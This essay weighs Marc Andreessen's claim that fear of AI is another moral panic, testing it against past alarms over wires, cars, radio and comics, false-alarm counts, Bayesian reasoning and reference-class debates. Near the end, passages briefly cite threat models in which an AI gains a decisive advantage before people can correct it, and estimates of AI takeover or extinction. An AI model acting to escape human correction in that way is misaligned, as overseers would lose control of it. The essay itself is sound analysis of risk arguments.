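# Andreessen's argument that AI fear is another moral panic, and the objection that he chose the wrong comparison

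## What Andreessen argued

*Why AI Will Save the World* is an essay by Marc Andreessen, an American investor and internet entrepreneur. He published it on June 6, 2023, on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. Andreessen predicts that artificial intelligence will improve almost everything people care about. He treats most of the fear of AI as a moral panic, like earlier panics over the electric light, the car, radio and the Internet. People who think the warnings about AI are overblown still make that comparison. Critics object that other, equally natural comparisons support the opposite conclusion, and that advanced AI may be unlike any of those earlier technologies.

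Andreessen made his name by co-creating Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, at the University of Illinois. By 2023 he was mainly an investor, and *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023) reported on the day the essay appeared that AI was core to many of the startups he backs. He is open about this interest and ends the essay by promising that he and his firm will support as many AI engineers as they can. A few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the analyst Ben Thompson said he had mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", meaning to promote what they already own. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were no purer. He also said that outsiders had dismissed the industry's products as trivial for years before switching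 to calling them evil, and that he thought both attacks were mistaken.

An investor's financial stake is a good reason to check his claims carefully, but it does not determine whether they are true. Andreessen applies the same rule to his opponents, at least in principle.

### The passage on moral panics

Andreessen compares fear of AI to earlier panics about technology in fewer than 200 words of an essay of nearly 7,000. After describing the benefits he expects from AI, he asks why other people foresee a horror instead. He answers that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, by which he means a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, or society, or both. He lists electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the Internet as examples. For evidence he cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old press alarms about new inventions, and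 says its history makes the pattern vividly clear. He adds that the present panic is not even the first one about AI.

He does not go through any of the four cases. He does not say, for example, what people feared from radio, how many feared it, or which of their fears came true.

Andreessen immediately adds two qualifications that retellings of the argument tend to omit. He grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same technologies that did enormous good, so the mere existence of a panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". He objects to panics because they inflate concerns that may be legitimate to the point where people find it harder to deal with serious problems.

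Andreessen makes his second qualification after a digression on motives. He borrows economists' terms for the two groups that gained from the American prohibition of alcohol, "Baptists" for the sincere reformers and "Bootleggers" for the people who stood to profit. He suspects that anyone who receives a salary or grant to warn about AI is probably a Bootlegger. But he then says that attacking people's motives is not enough, and that "we should consider the arguments" of both groups on their merits.

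Andreessen takes up five fears about AI, though he also returns more than once to the motives of people who warn about it and calls the movement concerned with AI risk a cult. He rejects four of the fears: that AI will kill everyone (a "category error", in his view, since AI is not alive), that it will ruin society through harmful output, that it will cause mass unemployment (he thinks economics shows the reverse), and that it will produce crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and proposes to meet it with existing law and with AI used for defense. He also warns of a danger he calls the greatest of all, that China will reach global dominance in AI before the West does, but doesn't consider whether that fear might also be a panic.

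### What "moral panic" means

The term "moral panic" comes from sociology, where Stanley Cohen gave it its classic treatment in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, in seaside towns in the 1960s. In Cohen's account, a panic starts when a condition, an event or a group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present the threat in a stylized, stereotyped form. Editors, clergy and politicians oppose it, experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and after a while the trouble fades or changes form. The "folk devils" are the people blamed for the threat.

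Cohen mostly described the course a panic takes. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in *Moral Panics* (1994), turned his description into a set of criteria. The most important one here is disproportion, meaning that public concern must exceed what the threat warrants. They suggested that an observer might detect disproportion when people circulate exaggerated or invented figures, pay far more attention to one danger than to an equally harmful one, or grow more alarmed while the danger has not grown.

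Andreessen applies the term "moral panic" to fear of machines, whereas Cohen used it for fear of people. Andreessen does supply some folk devils at the end of the essay, where he complains that doomsayers portray AI engineers as reckless villains. He agrees with the sociologists that a panic is out of proportion to the threat, and calls it irrational "by its very nature". Anyone who applies the term to a case therefore needs some estimate of how large the threat was, which newspaper clippings showing that people were afraid do not provide.

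### The outside view

Andreessen's argument is also an example of a familiar type of forecast called the outside view, though he does not use the term. Suppose a couple want to renovate their kitchen. They list the jobs, estimate how long each will take, and arrive at six weeks. This is the inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the case itself. A neighbor then tells them that twenty households on the street have done similar work, and that sixteen of them ran at least a month late. The twenty renovations form a reference class, the set of past cases to which one compares a new case to estimate how it will turn out. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here sixteen in twenty, or 80 percent. If the couple set their list aside and conclude that they will probably run a month late too, they are taking the outside view, a forecast from the base rate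 of similar past cases that leaves out the details of the new one.

Andreessen writes that each wave of fear about jobs comes with the claim that "this time is different". His complaint is similar to the one that gave the outside view its good reputation, which is that planners often believe their own project will escape the usual delays.

Andreessen's reference class consists of important new technologies that alarmed the public. He implies that the base rate for destroying the world or society is zero, though he counts neither the technologies nor the outcomes. He concedes that many technologies did lead to bad outcomes, so by his own account the base rate for lesser harms must be well above zero.

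### The argument step by step

Andreessen does not lay his case out formally. Put into premises, it runs:

1. Every important new technology has set off a moral panic.
2. Those panics were irrational.
3. The present alarm about AI is another of them.
4. So the alarm about AI should not guide policy.

The first premise is a sweeping historical claim, and the definition of a panic makes it more sweeping. If a panic is by nature out of proportion, then saying that radio caused one implies both that people worried about radio and that they worried too much. The second premise is true by definition, so only the first needs evidence.

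The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support in the passage. Andreessen simply exclaims that a "full-blown moral panic" is under way. The first two premises give a reason to expect some panic about AI, but they do not show that a particular warning is part of it, since foolish and sound alarms about the same thing can occur at the same time. Some critics go further and call the label "panic" circular. Andreessen's real support for the third premise comes elsewhere in the essay, where he claims that the fear of killer AI rests on a confusion, that its proponents offer no testable hypothesis, and that they behave like an apocalyptic sect. Those are inside-view arguments, about AI and the people who study it, and their strength does not depend on whether people once feared cars or other technologies.

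Andreessen's conclusion can be read as either the weak claim that alarm alone is poor evidence of danger or the strong claim that AI is safe.

A little probability shows how far apart these are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a technology is gravely dangerous, once people have panicked about it, equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(panic | dangerous) / P(panic | harmless)

If people panic over every important technology, the probability of panic is 1 whether the technology is dangerous or harmless, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. Someone who put the danger at 10 percent before the panic should still put it at 10 percent afterward. Even if people panicked over every dangerous technology but only four-fifths of harmless ones, the ratio would be 1.25, and the estimate would rise only to about 12 percent. The weak reading, that panic is not evidence of danger, therefore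 more or less follows from the first premise. But a ratio of 1 doesn't lower the estimate either. To get from "people always panic" to "AI is safe", Andreessen would also need to show how often the feared harms occurred and give some reason to think that AI belongs among the cases he has counted.

The moral-panic passage supports only the weak reading, and the two qualifications come close to stating it. The stronger claim appears elsewhere in the essay, where Andreessen says flatly that AI will not destroy the world and, near the end, calls the panics about killer AI and job losses "ungrounded". He bases that confidence on separate arguments about what AI is and how economies work. He does not claim that AI is safe in every respect, given what he says about criminals and China.

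If alarm is weak evidence of danger, legislators should not act merely because many people are frightened, but that does not mean they should ignore the reasons those people give. Andreessen's recommendation to push AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can" is justified only if those reasons are bad, and the history of the electric light cannot show that they are.

### The comparison since 2023

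Within weeks of the essay, Andreessen had extended the comparison beyond technology. He told Thompson that the alarm over AI resembled "COVID hysteria" and that every era has its own hysteria, citing the Salem witch trials, the rise of Nazism and the Russian Revolution (Fortune, 2023). He said he had felt obliged to step in because the hysteria was engulfing policymaking. In these examples, the frenzy itself did the damage. They give a reason to be wary of crowds, but because none involves a machine that people feared and then learned to live with, they offer no base rate for the dangers of new technology.

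Andreessen was still making the case in 2026. The Washington think tank CSIS introduced him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), its announcement of a June event. In January his firm reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation from the same month as his essay. Also that January, he called the panic over AI and jobs "totally off base" in the interview behind Lenny's Newsletter's *Marc Andreessen*. In May he spoke with the podcaster Joe Rogan in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). According to his firm's summary, he expects AI's long-run effect to be overwhelmingly positive despite growing public fear. In June he spoke with the writer Michael Malice in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice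 and Andreessen, 2026). According to the summary of that conversation, he said many common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity, and the two also discussed "the recurring historical pattern of technological disruption".

The notes to Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026), an April podcast recorded just after his firm had raised $15 billion, present him as arguing that "This Time Is Different". This fits awkwardly with his other appearances that spring. He was talking about AI's promise, and he thinks the technology has finally arrived after eighty years of false starts. Someone can consistently believe that AI is exceptional in its usefulness and ordinary in its dangers, but they are then no longer relying on precedent alone and need to explain why AI breaks with the past only in its usefulness.

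At least four commentators revived the comparison within eight days in September 2026, but they did not agree on the precedent. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, George Pitcher (2026), an Anglican priest and former business journalist, starts with the usual precedent, earlier scares about technology. He cites the Pessimists Archive on SATAN, a network-scanning tool from the 1990s that was supposed to bring fraud and chaos to financial markets, and adds the Millennium Bug, on which he worked in Britain's Cabinet Office. Pitcher writes that SATAN did no such harm because it was a controlled tool, and that the Millennium Bug crashed no aircraft because officials were "on top of it". These explanations are awkward for Andreessen because both describe people managing a hazard. Pitcher then says that AI alarm has more in common with the paranoia of Covid anti-vaxxers. Andreessen had used Covid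 the other way around when he complained, in the interview with Thompson, about masks and distancing rules, the measures of people who took the virus seriously. The title of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, also compares AI fear to the pandemic.

Marie Boran, a technology columnist in Ireland, stays closer to the original argument. Her *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) compares fear of AI to earlier alarm over "Frankenfoods", "grey goo" (tiny self-copying machines that eat the biosphere) and the first computers, which newspapers in the 1940s warned would reduce people to serfs. Her stronger evidence is a 1999 paper in *Science* by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics. By Boran's account, Gaskell found that the volume of media coverage, not the underlying risk, predicted public fear. If that holds generally, it directly supports the weak reading.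 Boran concedes one difference this time, that the loudest alarms come from the people who build AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) uses a different comparison class. He places the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade next to a century of predictions of ruinous war, including a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilization and Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving inescapably toward nuclear war. These are forecasts by eminent people, and inventions appear in them only as weapons. The comparison is less comforting than one with household technologies, because the next European war did come, though civilization survived it.

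In a November reply, *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) used track records to argue for alarm instead. He asks whether to believe experts who sound reasonable and have been wrong about AI for over a decade, or experts who sound insane and have been right. This is also an outside view, with past forecasts about AI as the reference class. But the people in Bregman's first group call AI a hoax, a con or a bubble, and Andreessen has never been one of them. Andreessen expects as much from the technology as the alarmed forecasters do, and disagrees with them only about whether it will end in catastrophe.

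## What the record of past alarms shows

Andreessen's first two premises are the historical claims that every important new technology has set off a moral panic and that those panics were irrational. For three of the technologies on his list, electric light, cars and radio, there is plenty of evidence about what people feared and what happened next. Comic books may be the best example he could have picked, but they are not on his list.

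### Electric light and overhead wires

New York began to light its streets with electricity in 1880. The arc lamps ran on high voltage, and the lighting companies strung their wires overhead among a tangle of telegraph, telephone and burglar-alarm lines. In April 1888 a 15-year-old peddler named Streiffer grabbed a dangling wire on East Broadway and died. Mandelstam's *Invisible but Essential*, a school text on the city's electrification, quotes a *New-York Daily Tribune* editorial that called it almost a pity the wire had not killed a millionaire, because public anger might then have forced the wires underground.

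In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd near New York's City Hall. His body hung there for more than an hour, according to a City University of New York local history. Three days later the mayor ordered the arc lights off and much of Manhattan went dark, Jonnes (2004) recounts in *New York City's First Blackout*. The NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid* quotes an 1889 coroner's report describing the overhead wires as "a constant danger to life".

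Some of the alarm was exaggerated, partly by a competitor. Harold Brown, an engineer with covert help from Thomas Edison's company, blamed the alternating-current systems of Edison's rival George Westinghouse for 30 deaths. A trade magazine investigated and could attribute at most two of them to Westinghouse. Brown was a Bootlegger in Andreessen's sense. Some of the forecasts were also wrong. An 1890 cable from New York, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reported that the city's electric light companies were "practically going out of business". But a writer with a book on electrification told Pocket that people took to electric light almost at once, and that the gas lighting it replaced "really was dangerous".

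But the wires did kill people, and burying them was the right remedy. A law already required this before the blizzard of March 1888 brought down poles all over the city. The companies fought the law in court, and one threatened to leave New York. After Feeks's death the judges stopped granting injunctions, and within a few years the poles were gone. On a smaller scale, the overhead wires of electric streetcars also fell and caught fire, and manufacturers responded by adding guard wires, as NPTEL's *Technology and the Urban Community Part II* describes. New Yorkers who feared the wires in 1889 were asking for roughly the measure that made electricity safe.

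### Automobiles

People feared that cars would kill pedestrians, especially children, and they did. In the 1920s American cities held parades and put up monuments for children killed by cars. In 1923 tens of thousands of people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device that would stop any car from going faster than 25 miles an hour. Local car dealers campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. For decades manufacturers resisted safety rules by blaming careless drivers and pedestrians.

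The United States passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from more than five in the mid-1960s to a little over one in the 2010s. Better roads, better medicine and campaigns against drunk driving contributed, but the government's road safety agency has estimated that seat belts, airbags and other vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Not every rule was sensible. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles from such rules until 1896.

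Road crashes still kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, by the World Health Organization's estimate. The fear of cars is hard to call irrational, even though cars did not destroy society and few people would give them up.

### Radio

Radio suits Andreessen's argument better. The psychologist Amy Orben begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. In 1941 Preston reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and in films, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. By then Americans owned 44 million radios, up from 1.5 million in 1923. A parenting magazine called parents "powerless to shut it out", and the *New York Times* ran an article on whether so much listening would make children ill.

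Hardly anyone worries about this now, and Orben remarks that many parents would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. Rules probably don't explain the change, because Preston made her diagnosis after broadcasters had adopted some standards for children's programs in the 1930s. Radio did its worst harm when the Nazis used it for propaganda and when a Rwandan station urged its listeners on to genocide in 1994. Worrying about children's nerves did not help people foresee either.

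### Comics

In 1953 American publishers sold 6.5 comic books for every person in the country, and more than 90 percent of children read them. The next year the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which used case studies of his young patients to argue that comics contributed to delinquency. The Senate held televised hearings, and the industry adopted a set of strict rules, the Comics Code, to head off regulation. The code "all but destroyed" horror, crime and adventure comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), an article from the CBLDF, a group that defends comics against censorship.

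Wertham's papers became widely available to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, went looking in them for letters from librarians and noticed that his notes did not match his book. In a 2012 article, she concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence", as quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*. An article from the University of Illinois News Bureau gives examples. Wertham split the words of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among what appear to be five different boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from the movies. He blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl he had never met, without mentioning her gang membership or her reading disability. He described one boy, who had abused another, as a devotee of Batman. According to his notes,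 the boy preferred Superman and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him.

Tilley writes in Boing Boing (2013) that some of Wertham's evidence was unaltered, and bad evidence of harm doesn't prove that comics were harmless. But evidence this flawed gives very little reason to think that the Code prevented any harm, and Orben notes that youth aggression remained a serious problem after comics had been cleaned up. The alarm over comics was out of proportion, Wertham had doctored evidence for it, and the response wrecked much of the industry.

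### Why the alarms recur

Orben's article is the strongest scholarly support for Andreessen's pattern. She describes a four-stage cycle. First, a new technology becomes popular, and people come to believe it must be changing society, often for the worse and especially for children. They connect it to existing worries, such as delinquency in the 1950s or teenage mental health now. Politicians then take up the cause, which wins them attention and lets them avoid harder problems, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the new one is bad for all children. Before they have good answers, a newer technology arrives and everyone moves on to it.

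Familiarity with a technology seems to reduce worry about it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. A 2026 paper, *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, suggests that some moral worries about AI may fade as worries about portable cameras did.

A fear can fade for reasons unrelated to whether it was correct. Orben writes that evidence did not settle the public's concerns about radio, comics, television or video games, and that society found something else to worry about. People also got used to cars even though cars continued to kill people. Orben's cases are nearly all media that children use in their free time, so her cycle describes fears like Preston's much better than fears of high-voltage wires.

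Orben herself writes that it is "just a matter of time" before someone invents a seriously harmful technology, and she complains that research is too slow to catch it. In 2025 she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell made the same complaint about AI. According to the University of Cambridge, they object that companies gave generative AI to millions of people before completing basic safety tests.

### False alarms and ignored dangers

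Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized this type of argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He was responding to a social media thread that said people had once feared coffee and implied that fear of AI is also unfounded. Alexander replies that people have also failed to worry about things that did enormous harm, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. A list of false alarms is useful only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he says showing that is somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". He adds in a footnote that coffee is a poor example anyway, because kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution and to some extent the coffeehouses did.

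Ignored dangers also count against the claim that *every* important technology sets off a panic. Chlorofluorocarbons came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for the toxic gases in refrigerators. They caused no great alarm until 1974, when two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer.

Alexander admits that people worried about AI argue in the same way. He had liked a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. The story is meant to make readers less sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But one mistaken claim of impossibility is no better evidence about AI than one mistaken panic, and experts have been right to call many other things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

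Alexander also explains why a longer list might not help. Finding a false alarm after looking for one tells you almost nothing, since everybody already knew there were some. An example counts for more if it turned up in an unbiased survey. The Pessimists Archive, Andreessen's main evidence, does not look like one. An admiring essay, the Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die*, calls everything in it "amusing in hindsight", a description that would not fit justified warnings such as those about asbestos.

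### The nearest thing to a count

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, came closest to the missing count. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting, and ended up with 88. They accepted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk was not there. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, list their verdict on each of the 88. Counted up, the verdicts are:

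| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 27 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 33 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were about a corn disease expected to return in 1971, swine flu in the United States in 1976, and food irradiation, which was long resisted. In 1976, a new flu strain infected soldiers at an army base, killing one, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It stopped after vaccinating 40 million people because of reports that the vaccine was causing a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was an overreaction,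 given what scientists believed at the time about how flu epidemics recur. Andreessen's second premise does not allow for alarms that are false but not irrational.

Unlike a press archive, this sample comes mostly from a few books whose authors were arguing that society worries too much. They had strong reason to choose the cases that best supported their argument, yet in about a third of them the danger was real.

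The share of false alarms could be higher than 4 in 88, though. The definition excludes alarms that regulators ignored, so the MMR scare does not count, although it was baseless and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. Many of the other cases were unresolved. If every unresolved case and every unregulated one turned out to be harmless, the total would be 48 of 88, or 55 percent. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria for a "real" risk were so loose that they could include risks that do not exist, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as fact. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is stronger than their evidence. The sample also consists mostly of chemicals, foods and medicines, and leaves out every danger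 that nobody complained about.

The review better illustrates another problem with lists of false alarms, which is that a warning can prevent the harm it predicts and then look like a false alarm in old newspapers. In the 1970s scientists found that the nitrites in bacon and ham could form carcinogens in the body. American regulators made producers use less nitrite in bacon and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within about twenty years the nitrite left in cured meat had fallen by four-fifths. In 1998 two critics of health scares described the arguments against nitrites as one of the great unfounded scares of recent times. The list of 88 also includes the destruction of the ozone layer, on the basis of a 1994 book, although governments had agreed in 1987 to cut back the chemicals responsible. Pitcher explains in the same way why the Millennium Bug did so little damage.

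### If people fear everything

If people panic over every new technology, Bayes' rule implies that their panic is no reason to worry more or less about any one of them. If people fear all of 100 new technologies and 5 are dangerous, the chance that a given one is dangerous is 5 percent, the same as if nobody had been afraid.

Fear is evidence about danger only if people are selective about what they fear. Suppose they fear 60 of the 100 technologies but overlook three of the five dangerous ones. Then 2 of the 60 feared technologies are dangerous, or about 3 percent, compared with 3 of the 40 they ignored, or 7.5 percent, and a panic would be mildly reassuring. If they had overlooked only one of the five, the figures would be about 7 percent and 2.5 percent, and a panic would be mildly worrying. Andreessen's argument depends on something like the first case, and his critics' argument on something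 like the second. Deciding which is closer to the truth would require the count that Alexander says nobody has made.

### A record kept by survivors

The historical record can't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. If each of 100 inventions had carried a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, humanity would have survived all of them about 37 percent of the time. The survivors would look back on 100 alarms and no extinctions, the same record they would have if every invention had been safe.

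Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that it leads people to underestimate the risk, and called the effect the "anthropic shadow". Teruji Thomas denied in 2024 that there is any such bias. One argument against the bias treats survival as ordinary evidence. Survival was certain if the inventions were safe and 37 percent likely if they were not, so it favors safety by a factor of about 2.7. That is only modest evidence, because someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would still give the dangerous one a chance of about 27 percent.

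The problem applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. If cars or radio had killed a tenth of humanity, we would know, so the record is good evidence that ordinary inventions do not cause catastrophes on that scale. But few of the recorded fears were about catastrophes that large. People feared that arc-light wires would electrocute people and that horror comics would turn children into delinquents, and humanity's survival does not show that they were wrong.

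## Whether the choice of comparison assumes the conclusion

An argument begs the question when one of its premises assumes its conclusion. Critics accuse Andreessen of doing this in both his use of the word "panic" and his choice of technologies to compare with AI.

### The word "panic"

Andreessen says that a moral panic is irrational by nature. On that definition, anyone who calls the alarm over AI a moral panic is already calling it unfounded. If they then dismiss the alarm because it is a moral panic, their reasoning is circular.

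Andreessen could avoid assuming his conclusion by using "panic" to mean any wave of public alarm, which AI has plainly caused. But his second premise, that past panics were irrational, would then be a historical claim rather than true by definition, and the record contradicts it for overhead wires and cars. His argument works only if "panic" means public alarm when he applies it to AI and irrational alarm when he draws his conclusion.

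Andreessen could also keep the loaded definition and show separately that the alarm is out of proportion, as he tries to do when he calls killer AI a category error. This isn't circular, but "panic" is then only a name for his conclusion.

His opponents can make the same mistake. Someone who calls skepticism about AI risk "denial" has assumed that the risk is real.

### A list of technologies that turned out well

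In *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* (2023), a writer who posts as stepanlos accused Andreessen of skewing the comparison. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. It also criticizes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had argued in a public debate that people once feared writing, the printing press and trains. The essay reconstructs both men's reasoning as an argument that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, and so people probably overestimate its risks.

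The technologies cited in the first step all turned out to be safe enough to keep. The list leaves out airships, carcinogenic food additives and the worst pesticides because the people who called them dangerous were right. According to stepanlos, the examples therefore show only that people overestimate the risks of technologies *that turned out to be safe*. Applying this to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe, which is the point in dispute.

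Suppose people have feared 100 technologies and 20 of them did great harm. An archive of fears that look silly in hindsight would include only fears about the other 80, so every entry would be reassuring. The next technology that people fear could still have a 20 percent chance of doing great harm.

The criticism that the comparison assumes its conclusion applies more to the Pessimists Archive than to Andreessen's own wording. He writes about important new technologies that set off a panic, and people can tell whether a technology belongs in that class before they know how it turned out. Cars belong in it, for example, even though they have killed millions of people. The class would assume the conclusion only if outcomes decided what went into it, as with "technologies that people foolishly feared". The Archive, which he cites as evidence, probably does select its examples by outcome. That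 makes his mistake biased sampling rather than circular reasoning, and a more complete list could correct it.

A commenter objected that few technologies were safe to begin with. Engines, for example, caught fire many times before engineers learned to add firewalls and fire suppression. On this view, the record of past technologies is reassuring about AI only if people can survive their early mistakes with it. The same commenter noted that people who argue for doom deny this, because they think an AI could gain a decisive advantage before anyone could correct the mistake. stepanlos replied that the essay is not an argument for or against doom. Someone could just as easily start from airships, say that many new technologies proved impossible to make safe, and conclude that AI probably will too.

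### One case, many classes

Even when a comparison class is chosen fairly, other fair choices can give different answers. The couple renovating their kitchen know that 16 of 20 renovations on their street ran at least a month late. Suppose five of those households used the builder they have hired, and only one of the five ran late. The couple's chance of a long delay is 80 percent if they compare themselves with the whole street and 20 percent if they compare themselves with the builder's customers. If the late customer was also the only one of the five with an old house like theirs, comparing themselves with that customer alone gives 100 percent, based on a single case.

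This is the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes, and each may give it a different probability. Philosophers usually treat this as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is the frequency of an outcome within a class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide anyone. In the classical theory, a probability depends on how one divides the possibilities into equally likely cases. In logical theories, probability is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence one includes. In propensity theories, it is the tendency of a physical setup to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features one counts as part of the setup.

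Subjectivists say that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. The most permissive of them avoid the problem by requiring only that those beliefs be consistent with one another, which lets the couple believe almost anything about their kitchen. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why probability should guide what people do.

Hájek thinks that treating every probability as conditional resolves part of the puzzle. The chance of delay given the street and the chance of delay given the builder do not conflict. But he concedes that the couple still have to decide which one to act on. Similarly, the rate of catastrophe among alarming inventions and the rate among species that met a cleverer competitor can both be correct, so Andreessen needs a reason to rely on the first.

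The traditional advice is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. No machine yet outperforms people at everything, so there are no statistics for the class of machines that do.

### Reference class tennis

In 2010 a user named taw argued on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, that people should dismiss the "singularity", the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. The user put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and said that such beliefs had never once come true. This compares AI to past prophecies, whereas Andreessen compares it to past inventions. Several readers answered that the Industrial Revolution had brought a new world. One put taw's own skepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and said that this class also had a success rate of zero.

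Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) by naming two other classes that fit equally well. The economist Robin Hanson had grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would instead group AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design. He wrote that whichever forecast came true, people would say afterward that AI had been similar to the class behind that forecast and different from the others. He called the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis".

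Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view sometimes works very well. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before. The experimenters also asked when they had finished similar work in the past, and the students correctly answered one day before the deadline. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, because the next essay is as similar to the past essays as they are to each other. He argues that the outside view has proved reliable only where the new case is this similar to the old ones.

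Hanson objected in the comments that he had never offered his growth figures as conclusive. He considered the difference between inside and outside views a matter of degree, and thought what mattered was how well grounded a forecaster's categories are. He suggested that Yudkowsky check how well other people had done when they reasoned with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". In a related discussion, another participant defended long-range outside views by arguing that people who ignored the details of coal shortages, recessions and landslide elections, and expected a return to normal, were usually right. The reply was that things had in fact gone on as before in these cases, and that nuclear weapons and powered flight were counterexamples.

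Andreessen's examples seem too different to treat as samples of one kind of thing. Electric wires electrocuted people, cars ran them over, and radio spread propaganda. This variety helps his argument in one respect, because if civilization survived all of these technologies, the reason can't be something peculiar to one of them. But people operated all of them, and much of the dispute is about whether people will continue to operate AI.

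### Putting numbers on the classes

Scott Alexander showed that different comparisons can give opposite base rates in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen written a few months before Andreessen's essay. He counted about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which wiped out humanity, for a base rate of about 0 percent. But he also counted about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species followed an earlier one and wiped it out, which puts the base rate at about 100 percent. He argued that anyone who cites a base rate has to defend their choice of it.

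The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to do this systematically in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023). For each of several classes he gathered estimates of how often something like extinction occurs, and averaged them with weights that he chose by judgment. These are his figures for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted mean |
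|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The highest mean is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species, then to the known threats, and considers the AI and product figures the least informative. Across all the classes, the ordinary average is 3.75 percent, while the geometric mean, which very small estimates pull down much further, is 0.03 percent. The choice of average alone changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred.

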